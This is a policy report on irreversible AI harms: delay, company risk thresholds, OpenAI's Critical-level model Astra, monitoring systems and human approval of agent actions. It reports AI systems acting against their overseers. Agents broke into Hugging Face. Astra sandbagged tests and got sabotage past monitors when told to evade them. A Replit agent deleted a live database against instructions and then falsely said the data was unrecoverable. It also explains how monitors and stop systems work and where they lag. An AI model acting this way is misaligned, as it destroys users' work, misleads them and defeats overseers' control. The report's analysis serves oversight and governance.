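The two models have more in common than their conclusions suggest. In both, irreversibility is a reason for caution, at least for people who would otherwise have gone ahead. They differ on where the evidence comes from, which probably varies from one harm to another. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether an AI system gives useful instructions for making a toxin, but they can't easily test what happens to a profession when every client has an AI translator.

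### Delay can also cause permanent losses

Waiting doesn't keep every choice open if it does permanent damage itself. Sunstein makes this objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle, though he supports the option argument. There are often irreversible losses on both sides, and a regulator who looks at only one side can make things worse. Suppose a hospital waits a year before using an AI system that detects sepsis early. Some patients the system would have saved may die that year, and their deaths are as permanent as any a faulty system might cause.

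This is a strong objection to treating delay as harmless, but delay can still be right, because the losses from waiting and from release can differ greatly in size and likelihood. In the tutor example, waiting beats immediate release by 5, so the delay would have to cause a further permanent loss of more than 5 to make immediate release the better choice. A regulator should count the loss to pupils who will finish school during the year of waiting without help they needed.

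Weighing costs and benefits is harder when people can't agree on what a loss is worth. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* points out that Sunstein himself had accepted that cost-benefit analysis might be unsuitable for irreversible losses. But a regulator that stops weighing costs and benefits altogether has no way to choose between two permanent losses, such as deaths from a faulty sepsis detector and deaths from having no detector.

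A better reply is to delay fewer systems. A regulator can allow the sepsis detector under close supervision and delay the tutor until its study is finished. For the same reason, Acemoglu and Lensman prefer sector-specific rules to a single rule for all AI.

### Some evidence comes only from deployment

The argument for waiting also depends on evidence arriving in the meantime. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he takes the risks of AI seriously but thinks the only way to address them properly is "to ship product and learn".

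Gans notes that laboratory tests can show a system's direct effects but miss the ways people adapt to it. For example, generative AI may discourage pupils at first by making schoolwork harder to assess, but later give them new and more personal ways to learn. A short trial could then make a useful tutor look harmful. Tests could also miss real harms, as when a social media algorithm seems harmless until millions of people use it.

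However, learning from use doesn't require releasing a system to everyone. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a two-stage procedure. The regulator first decides whether a developer may release its system immediately or must test it on a limited group of users. If the regulator requires a test, it then uses the results to decide whether the developer may release the system widely or must withdraw it.

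In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the chance of learning something useful rises quickly with the first few users and more slowly after that, so a small trial can provide much of the information with far less risk. They find that this procedure works better than taxing developers for expected or actual harm. A tax changes a developer's behaviour only to the extent that the developer expects to cause harm, and a regulator can't observe how optimistic a developer is.

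Guerreiro and colleagues recall that people often found it implausible that companies would hold back a product to learn about its risks to society. They now cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, announced in April 2026, in which the company restricted access to its model Claude Mythos to learn about the risks before a wider release.

A limited trial is still a poor way to learn about some irreversible harms. If 500 pupils test the tutor, it can harm at most those 500. But if a model can help someone design a dangerous virus, one malicious user in the trial may be enough to harm many people outside it. The trial also has to be reversible, which rules out publishing the model's weights as a first step. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, early results are an imperfect guide to long-run effects. A trial might show within a term that pupils write worse essays, but it would take much longer to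 show that they never catch up.

For harms like the virus, learning by doing is often the most dangerous way to learn, so regulators have to rely on laboratory tests, expert judgement and evidence from weaker models. If they can learn very little from those, the choice is between releasing the system now and never releasing it. In the tutor example, if the harm is permanent, releasing the tutor now is better when the chance of harm is below 12.5%, and never releasing it is better when the chance is higher.

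### Temporary restrictions can become permanent

A restriction preserves the choice to release a system later only if someone eventually lifts it, which may not happen. An official may lose her job for approving a harmful system, but few people will blame her for failing to approve a beneficial one. Companies already in the market may lobby to keep the restriction because it keeps competitors out. And if evidence about a system comes only from its use, a ban prevents people from gathering the evidence that could justify lifting it.

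In the tutor example, releasing now is worth 4, and a restriction that nobody ever lifts is worth 0. If a one-year restriction has a 30% chance of becoming permanent, waiting is worth 6.3, which is still better than releasing now. Releasing now becomes the better choice once that chance exceeds about 56%.

Rules can have lasting effects even before they apply. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo on medical implants, where patenting fell by 35% after it appeared that product liability law might be extended. If developers abandon a line of research because they expect strict rules, relaxing the rules later may not bring it back.

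The usual remedy is to set an end date or a condition for lifting the restriction in advance. Acemoglu and Lensman's policy of keeping AI out of the most dangerous sectors includes an end date. Their taxes fall as society grows more confident that no disaster is coming, and rise as the technology becomes more capable. In the long run, the taxes disappear only if people learn about the risk faster than the technology's productivity grows. If capabilities improve quickly and safety research is slow, a restriction meant to be temporary could rightly last for a long time.

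So far, the EU's experience with AI gives little support to the fear of permanent restrictions. Legislators postponed most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems before those duties took effect. This is only one case, and it concerns general duties rather than a ban on a particular system, but it suggests that political pressure can weaken a precaution as well as preserve it.

### Resilience instead of prevention

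The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether restricting AI is the right response. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will spread through society gradually, as electricity did, and that nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to base drastic policies on it. They think governments should concentrate on resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it.

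Much of this work takes place outside the AI model. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, so Narayanan and Kapoor prefer email filters and other defences that work no matter who wrote the message. They also warn that limiting powerful models to a few companies is hard to enforce and creates single points of failure, because one leak defeats a policy that depends on keeping a model secret.

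Building resilience can sometimes make an otherwise irreversible harm reversible, as a backup does for a deleted database. Gans suggests a similar protection against faked history, a public library of digital records with timestamps that nobody can alter, so that people can later tell a real document from one that AI has doctored. Someone has to create the library before the fakes become convincing.

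Resilience also has two serious advantages over a policy that relies on approval before release. It helps against systems that no regulator can restrict, such as a leaked model or one from a country with no AI rules, and it doesn't require anyone to predict which system will cause the harm.

The main weakness of relying on resilience is that some harms, such as the death in the hospital waiting room, have no equivalent of a backup. Some defences also take years to build. If a model that helps people design viruses is ready this year but the capacity to make vaccines quickly is five years away, resilience is no reason to release the model now and may be a reason to wait.

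Building resilience does not always make it wise to adopt AI faster. Gans finds that when people learn about harms by using AI, and can still reverse its adoption, better protection weakens the case for adopting early to learn, because there is less harm left to discover. When people learn about harms in the lab and adoption is irreversible, better protection does favour faster adoption.

In many cases resilience and restriction can be combined. Suppose schools could protect pupils from permanent harm by having them write one essay a week without the tutor. If the tutor turned out to be harmful, the pupils would catch up within a year, and the harm would be 30 instead of 150. Releasing the tutor now would then be worth 16 minus the burden of the essays, which is better than waiting for the study as long as that burden is less than 7. But the essays have to start when the tutor does, because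 they can't help a pupil who has already lost the skill permanently. A regulator could therefore let schools use the tutor immediately, on condition that they set the essays from the first week.

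## Risk thresholds that can stop development or release

Having pupils write weekly essays without the AI tutor would protect most of them, but a few might still lose the ability to write. Someone has to decide whether that remaining risk is acceptable, and sometimes the right decision is to stop development or release.

### The risk management cycle

Suppose a company wants to sell a hospital an AI system that sorts emergency patients by urgency. The company could take these steps:

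1. Identify the harm. The system could give a low priority to someone who needs urgent care, and the patient could die waiting.
2. Estimate its likelihood and severity. In tests, the system makes this mistake with 1 patient in 2,000. The hospital sees 40,000 emergency patients a year, so it should expect 20 mistakes, and its doctors think 2 of those patients would die.
3. Set an acceptance criterion. Nurses who sort patients without AI make mistakes that cost about one life a year. The company decides that its system must do better than that.
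4. Add safeguards. A nurse re-examines every low-priority patient within 15 minutes and catches 80% of the mistakes.
5. Judge the residual risk. Four mistakes a year get past the nurse, which means about 0.4 deaths.
6. Proceed or stop. Since 0.4 is less than 1, the company can sell the system. If the nurse caught only 40% of the mistakes, the figure would be 1.2, and the company would have to improve the system or drop it.

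A company should set the criterion before seeing any test results, because once it has spent millions it will be tempted to choose a criterion its system meets. The company also has to repeat the steps after the sale, because nurses who find that the system is nearly always right may check less carefully and then catch fewer than 80% of its mistakes.

Some patients die even when a system meets the criterion. Over five years, this one would lead to about two deaths, and the argument for using it is that relying on nurses alone would lead to about five.

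### How a single score can hide irreversibility

Organisations often reduce a risk to one number, the expected loss, by multiplying the likelihood of a loss by its size. Two very different risks can then look the same:

- A 10% chance of a recoverable $10 million loss: 0.1 × $10 million = $1 million
- A 1 in 100,000 chance of an unrecoverable $100 billion loss: 0.00001 × $100 billion = $1 million

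A 10% chance of losing $10 million and a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $100 billion both have an expected loss of $1 million. A company that ranks risks by expected loss would treat them alike, but they call for different measures. If the $10 million loss is a wiped database, a backup that saves 90% of its value would cut the expected loss to $100,000. No backup helps with the $100 billion loss, so the company can only make it less likely. Expected loss also leaves out option value, the benefit of waiting until more evidence arrives.

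The 10% estimate is also much easier to check. A company that takes that risk every month will have a fair idea after a few years whether 10% is about right. A statistical rule of thumb is that after n trials without an event, its chance per trial could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. After 1,000 safe releases of comparable AI models, the chance of disaster could therefore still be 0.3% per release, which is 300 times the estimate of 1 in 100,000. Confirming that estimate would take about 300,000 safe releases.

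One solution is to record separately whether people could recover from a loss, and to cap the chance of unrecoverable losses regardless of the average loss. A one-in-a-million cap on the chance of unrecoverable losses above $1 billion would rule out the $100 billion risk but not the $10 million one. However, a strict cap ignores benefits, so it could block a system that would save more lives than it endangers. A company could instead keep the single score and count unrecoverable losses at, say, five times their value. That is better than ignoring the difference, but someone has to choose the multiplier, and people who see only the final score won't know what it was.

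### Who sets the thresholds

Estimating the chance that a chatbot will help someone start an epidemic is much harder than counting a triage system's mistakes. Developers of the most capable models therefore rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they have promised to add stronger safeguards or stop. A developer can test whether a model helps a novice make a known pathogen without knowing how many novices will try.

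Article 9 of the EU AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, is closer to the triage example. Providers must first reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for what remains, and give users information and training. They must judge the residual risk acceptable both for each hazard and for the system overall. They must also test the system before sale against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. But the Act gives no figure for acceptable risk, so two companies selling triage systems could choose different limits. It defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and Article 9 has no separate test for irreversibility.

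Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice define tiers of systemic risk, including at least one tier that their model has not reached. They add a safety margin to allow for errors in their tests and safeguards, and continue with development, release or use only if they judge the risk acceptable. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework applies such a margin by treating a model as having crossed a threshold when OpenAI can't rule this out, and by treating test results as a lower bound on the model's ability. The framework has three tiers each for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but none yet for harmful manipulation, so no tier would stop OpenAI from releasing a model that is very good at spreading false stories before an election.

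NIST's framework leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate, but advises stopping development and deployment safely when catastrophic risks are present, until the organisation can manage them. A company can ignore this advice without penalty.

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical threshold also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI's leadership appoints staff to a Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, and the group recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they name, makes the decision and can act without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse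 it.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers AI systems that could carry out sabotage, and one covers automated research. None covers cyberattacks. For each threshold, Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't promise to meet the industry standard alone.

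Under the sabotage threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that its AI systems won't carry out sabotage that "irreversibly and substantially" raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic adds that irreversible sabotage would generally go unnoticed. If an AI system secretly corrupts the training of its successor, engineers can retrain the successor if they find out in time. Otherwise, the successor may help train the next model, and so on.

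At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough for development or release to go ahead. If the decision depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already dangerous, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must also approve the assessment.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. When a model reaches one, an internal governance body reviews the case that the model is safe before the company releases it. The company extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

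| Framework | Who sets the threshold | Who decides or can overrule | When it can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Provider | Provider; national authorities can step in once the system is on sale | Before sale |
| EU Code | Developer | Developer; the European Commission can step in under the Act | During development, before release or use |
| NIST framework | Each organisation | The same organisation | At any stage, as advice |
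| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | Chief executive; the board can reverse the decision | High: before release. Critical: during development |
| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic | Chief executive and safety officer; in some cases the board and the trust | At any stage, with few fixed stopping points |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Google DeepMind | Internal governance body | Before release, and for some models before large-scale internal use |

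### Astra, the first model at OpenAI's Critical level

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to halt further development of a model at the Critical threshold until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. For cybersecurity, a model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. An attacker with such a model could do permanent damage, for instance by erasing a hospital's records and their backups.

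OpenAI began pausing work before it knew how capable its model Astra was. After agents running on other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company stopped research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly and then reviewed the jobs one by one. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The pause covered some of Astra's training.

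On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. As of 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold and a significant number of other jobs were waiting for more secure computers, though smaller training runs continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after new safety and security requirements were in place, and designated Astra as Critical four days later.

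As evidence, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which the company's experts gave Astra a widely used browser to attack and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version that lacked some protections, and after another 12 hours it had adapted the attack to the official release. It also took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, up from 34 for the previous model, but observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. On that evidence, OpenAI could perhaps have argued that Astra fell short of the threshold, so the designation looks cautious.

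The safeguards covered both misuse by people and unauthorised actions by Astra itself:

- OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model, limited who could use them and isolated risky jobs from the internet.
- It monitored Astra's reasoning and actions whenever the model used tools. If staff could not dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes, they were expected to pause the activity.
- New versions had to pass alignment tests before employees could use them, and then went through a period of restricted use.
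- OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In tests with prompts designed to get around its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the previous model.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. It also said the stronger security had brought great cost and delays to its research. So the threshold, together with the Hugging Face breach, changed how the company worked.

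Astra went on general release on 3 September, two days after the Critical designation. OpenAI's leadership had judged the safeguards sufficient, following the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. The public version had restrictions on cyberattacks. OpenAI first offered the model's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later.

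Whether OpenAI kept its 2025 promise depends on how strictly the promise is read. OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra, but it had promised to halt only until it had specified adequate safeguards, and by the day of the designation it believed it had both specified them and put them in place. A stricter reader could object that the 2025 framework lists detailed security controls for High models but none for Critical ones. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but on 18 August the update was still only planned. The company was therefore deciding which safeguards a Critical model needed in the same weeks that it was judging whether Astra had them.

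The residual risk is hard to judge from outside OpenAI. A refusal rate of 91.5% means 8.5% of the test requests got through. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would succeed at least once about 83% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other defences, such as filters and account bans. But when one success is enough to cause the harm, the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds matters more than the average refusal rate.

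Astra was also harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past the monitors. OpenAI responds that these results come mainly from tests with such instructions, and that Astra breaks security rules less often than the previous model. This is reassuring about Astra, but a capability threshold is only useful if tests show what a model can do, and a later model might hide its abilities without being told to.

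### Anthropic's training delay

Developers can also pause without reaching a threshold. In August 2026, Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Three months later, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident had prompted the delay, but the company wanted more time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

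Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, its forecasters estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5% to 7% of the delay. It is plausible that the postponement would be much shorter than the delay, because Anthropic would continue its smaller-scale research and its competitors would not be waiting.

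However, postponing dangerous capabilities is only one possible benefit. If thieves copy a model's weights, the developer can't regain control of them, so it makes sense to improve security before the weights exist. Six weeks of security work could prevent a theft even if it barely delayed dangerous models. How much the work helps depends on what Anthropic manages to fix by January.

Lifland thinks the delay is a step in the right direction but far too small. His group thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. They would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate that agreement. Amodei replies that a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable, since authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose great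 benefits. He believes companies can build AI safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

### Criticisms of company thresholds

A developer that sets a threshold, tests its own model and decides whether the safeguards are good enough has a conflict of interest. A delay costs it money and customers, while most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on OpenAI's 2025 framework, criticizes the sections on safeguards for not specifying how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. OpenAI's test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and careful readers could disagree about whether they meet that standard.

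The developers have some outside checks. OpenAI may ask outside experts to test models and safeguards if it thinks a release warrants this. Anthropic promises an outside review of its risk report if a model crosses the automated research threshold and the report's public version leaves out important information. The reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their disagreements. But they can't block a release, and they have about 30 days after receiving the report to give their opinion, so the board may see the report first. Anthropic thinks it would be best for third parties to govern all the leading developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate.

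Companies can also rewrite their promises. Anthropic's earlier policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, committed the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, in an update that *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) calls the policy's most significant yet. By July it had revised the policy four more times. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, argues that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments, but says it is better for the company to admit this than to break a promise quietly.

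Anthropic argues in its defence that one company can't control the total risk. If it paused while less careful developers carried on, they would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. It still promises to delay if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else in automating AI research. OpenAI's framework has a similar exception. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided this does not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

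The defence is reasonable when a competitor would cause the same harm anyway. If any criminal can already get help with a cyberattack from another company's model, a refusal by Anthropic's model prevents little. The defence is weaker when each new model adds a separate chance of disaster. Suppose that competitors' models create a 5% chance of an irreversible catastrophe and Anthropic's next model would raise it to 6%. A pause would then lower the total risk, unless the loss of Anthropic's safety research raised the risk from competitors' models by at least one percentage point. Nobody has measured that effect, and a company that wants to continue has a reason to overestimate it.

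A threshold that applies only to release can't prevent harm during testing. The Hugging Face breach happened inside OpenAI's own research programme, so a limit on release would not have stopped it. OpenAI now monitors all Astra models that use tools, including during training and evaluation. Anthropic's policy also covers internal models, but one of its requirements allows the company 30 days to publish a risk analysis after finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. By then, employees may have been using the model for weeks. For harms during internal use, continuous monitoring and limits on what the model can access are likely to help more than a report.

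The breach also shows how much safeguards depend on the first estimate of a model's ability. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. If a developer applies its strictest safeguards only to models it considers dangerous, a dangerous model that it underestimates won't get them. OpenAI's rule of assuming that a model has crossed a threshold when tests can't rule it out is a good response, and with Astra it brought the safeguards forward by more than three weeks. But the rule only helps if someone suspects the danger and runs the right tests.

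Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit organisation for AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step. He wants pacing that is predictable and verifiable across all leading companies, instead of each company deciding as it goes along. Each developer would then know in advance that its competitors had to stop at the same point, which would remove much of Anthropic's reason for refusing to commit alone.

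According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei's November essay proposes principles for American legislation that include mandatory risk assessment, testing and auditing, and a speed limit to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. Outside evaluators would also work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. They could watch how a company uses a model internally, months before the public or a regulator would otherwise see it. But to prevent irreversible harm at that stage, they would need the power to stop the work or a quick way to reach someone who has it.

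## Human approval before actions that cannot be undone

A developer can withhold a dangerous model, but a model that is safe enough to release can still delete the wrong file or pay the wrong person. These mistakes matter more as companies give AI agents access to email accounts, databases and payment systems. A person can prevent such a mistake only if she steps in before the agent acts.

### Approval, interruption and review

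Suppose an airline's AI agent is about to email 4,000 passengers that the airline has cancelled their flight, which is false. A manager could oversee the agent in three ways:

- Prior approval: the agent drafts the email, and nothing goes out until she agrees.
- Interruption: the agent starts sending, and she watches and can stop it.
- Later review: she reads a record of the agent's work the next morning.

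After a later review, she can apologise, pay refunds and fix the agent, but a passenger who believed the email and stayed at home has already missed a sister's wedding. Only requiring human approval beforehand or interrupting the agent could have prevented that.

Interruption helps only if the manager can stop the agent before it finishes. If the agent sends ten emails a second, it needs almost seven minutes to reach all 4,000 passengers. If she notices the mistake after two minutes and stops the agent a minute later, 1,800 of them get the false email. If the agent sends all the emails at once, she can't protect anyone. With prior approval, the agent's speed doesn't matter because no email goes out until she approves it, but she also has to spend time checking every correct email.

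### What the frameworks require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is mostly about interrupting AI systems. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, according to the text in INNOQ's *Article 14*. The European Commission's *Article 14* says overseers must be able to decide not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. The system must then halt in a safe state, since stopping halfway through a task can cause damage.

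*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that the Act uses oversight mainly for risks that remain after providers have met its other requirements, such as those on accuracy and cybersecurity. The Act has no general rule that a person must approve an irreversible action in advance. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to photographs, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law can exempt some police and border uses from this requirement.

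From December 2027, a nurse in the earlier hospital example must therefore be able to override the triage system when it gives a patient low priority, but Article 14 won't require her to check the patient before he goes to the waiting room.

NIST's voluntary framework advises organisations to have ways to override, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use, and to make clear who is responsible for doing so. Organisations can use the same arrangements to withdraw a whole model. But someone must first notice that the system is performing badly, so this advice helps more with recurring mistakes than with a single irreversible one.

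Singapore's guidance is the most direct. The current version of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, advises organisations to define checkpoints that require human approval. One of its four categories is "Irreversible actions e.g. permanently deleting data, sending communications, making payments". The others are high-stakes actions, unusual behaviour, and limits that users set for themselves. The government launched the framework in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), and Conventus Law lists it among the country's non-binding instruments.

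That wording covers a lot of ordinary work. A company that followed it literally would need 300 approvals a day for an agent that sends 300 routine emails a day. But the framework lets each organisation define its own checkpoints, so a company could reasonably exempt standard receipts and require approval for cancellation notices.

IMDA describes how Dayos, a software company, decided which internal IT requests need human approval. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. Its AI agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, which are only partly reversible, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent doesn't handle the last 10%, which include security changes.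 Dayos rightly relies on later review only for requests where mistakes can still be corrected.

### Stopping a research model within 35 seconds

According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the company can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of deciding to stop it. OpenAI announced this system in November 2026. Olivier (2026) reports in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* that an alert before the announcement did not lead to the expected stop.

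凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), an article from a Chinese news site, describes how it works:

1. A second AI model monitors the reasoning and actions of the model that OpenAI is training or testing.
2. If the monitor finds a possible problem, it raises an alert or pauses the job itself, depending on the risk.
3. To stop a job, the monitor sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
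4. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't.

A stop can take up to 35 seconds because the software keeps a temporary copy of the permissions. OpenAI wants to make it instant. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the system is working again. This is a sensible default for research because an unnecessary stop wastes time and money but rarely hurts anyone. The system covers all of OpenAI's research on frontier models and is being extended to other research. OpenAI's public services have separate arrangements for stopping a model.

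The 35 seconds start when a person or the monitor decides to stop the job. If a person decides, the delay can be much longer, because OpenAI allows up to 30 minutes to dismiss a top-priority alert. Even in 35 seconds, an agent that acts every two seconds can take 17 more actions. A refusal prevents only the model's next step, so if the model has already sent a deletion command to another computer, that computer will probably carry it out. Control Room should therefore be more useful against a long operation, such as a break-in with many steps, than against a single deletion.

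### How often agents take irreversible actions

The best figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The company used its model Claude to classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, the individual steps in which an agent uses a tool, from customers who run its models through their own software. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

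The 73% is an upper limit, because Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when there was none. It is also an average over all actions, so it could be high even if few irreversible actions involved a person. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on the most complex.

The 0.8% is uncertain too. Claude judged each call without seeing the whole task. Some calls were probably part of tests, which would make the real number of irreversible actions smaller. But nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version of their work. The share could well be higher in sales or banking.

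Agents are also getting more tools that can change things. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) examined 177,436 tools for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Developers published the tools between November 2024 and February 2026 using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Stein used a classifier to sort them into tools that read data, analyse it or act, for example by editing a file or sending money. Over the 16 months, tools that act rose from 27% to 65% of tool use.

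Stein measured use by downloads, which don't show whether an agent ever ran a tool, and a tool that takes actions may only do something trivial. Payments are a clearer case. The number of published servers (packages of tools) that let agents make payments rose from 46 in January 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the research. Many of these servers handle cryptocurrency transactions, which may be impossible to reverse.

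New York's RAISE Act relies on the computing power used in training, but that is a poor guide to what an agent can do with a payment tool. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that regulators should also consider an agent's autonomy, its tools and where people use it.

### A deleted database that came back

Agents have already deleted live databases by mistake, and Stein attributes this to agents having tools for irreversible actions. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

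The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. He tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would automatically keep test databases separate from live ones.

Lemkin had told the agent to get his approval first, but nothing in the software blocked the deletion until he gave it. IMDA advises companies to enforce approval through the system itself where they can, because an agent may "forget" an instruction. The deletion turned out to be reversible because a usable copy existed, though Lemkin could easily have believed the agent when it said otherwise and given up.

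### What approval costs

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, 1% of them are irreversible, and a person needs 30 seconds to check one. The daily work is:

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 30 seconds = 300,000 seconds, or about 83 hours

If each reviewer spends six hours a day on requests, the company needs 14 reviewers. Checking every action would take almost 1,400.

| What people check | Requests a day | Hours a day |
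|---|---|---|
| Every action | 1,000,000 | 8,333 |
| The irreversible 1% | 10,000 | 83 |
| 0.8%, the share in Anthropic's sample | 8,000 | 67 |

At €30 an hour, 83 hours of review cost about €2,500 a day, or 25 cents for each irreversible action. That is a small expense for checking a €5,000 payment but far too much for checking a parking receipt. The cost rises quickly if the decisions are difficult. A reviewer who needs five minutes to understand what a command will do can check only 72 a day, so the company would need about 140 reviewers.

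Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action an AI agent takes, because this would slow work down without necessarily making anyone safer. It found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work the agent does on its own) compared with 5% for new users. On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it.

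Anthropic sells agents and benefits when customers face fewer interruptions, but its argument against requiring approval for every action is sound, because only about 1% of actions are irreversible. The case for requiring approval is stronger for that 1%. Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds, which leaves a user little time to notice a bad command. And as Anthropic acknowledges, programmers can usually test code before they release it, but it is too late to check an email once it has been sent.

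### Reviewers who approve out of habit

The 14 reviewers are useful only if they catch mistakes. If 1 in 200 of the irreversible actions is wrong, only three or four of the 720 requests each reviewer sees in a six-hour day are mistakes. A reviewer who approves every request will be right 99.5% of the time, and may not find out about the mistakes for weeks.

Reviewers may come to trust a reliable agent too much and check its actions less carefully, which researchers call automation bias. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, they chose the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists were correct about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

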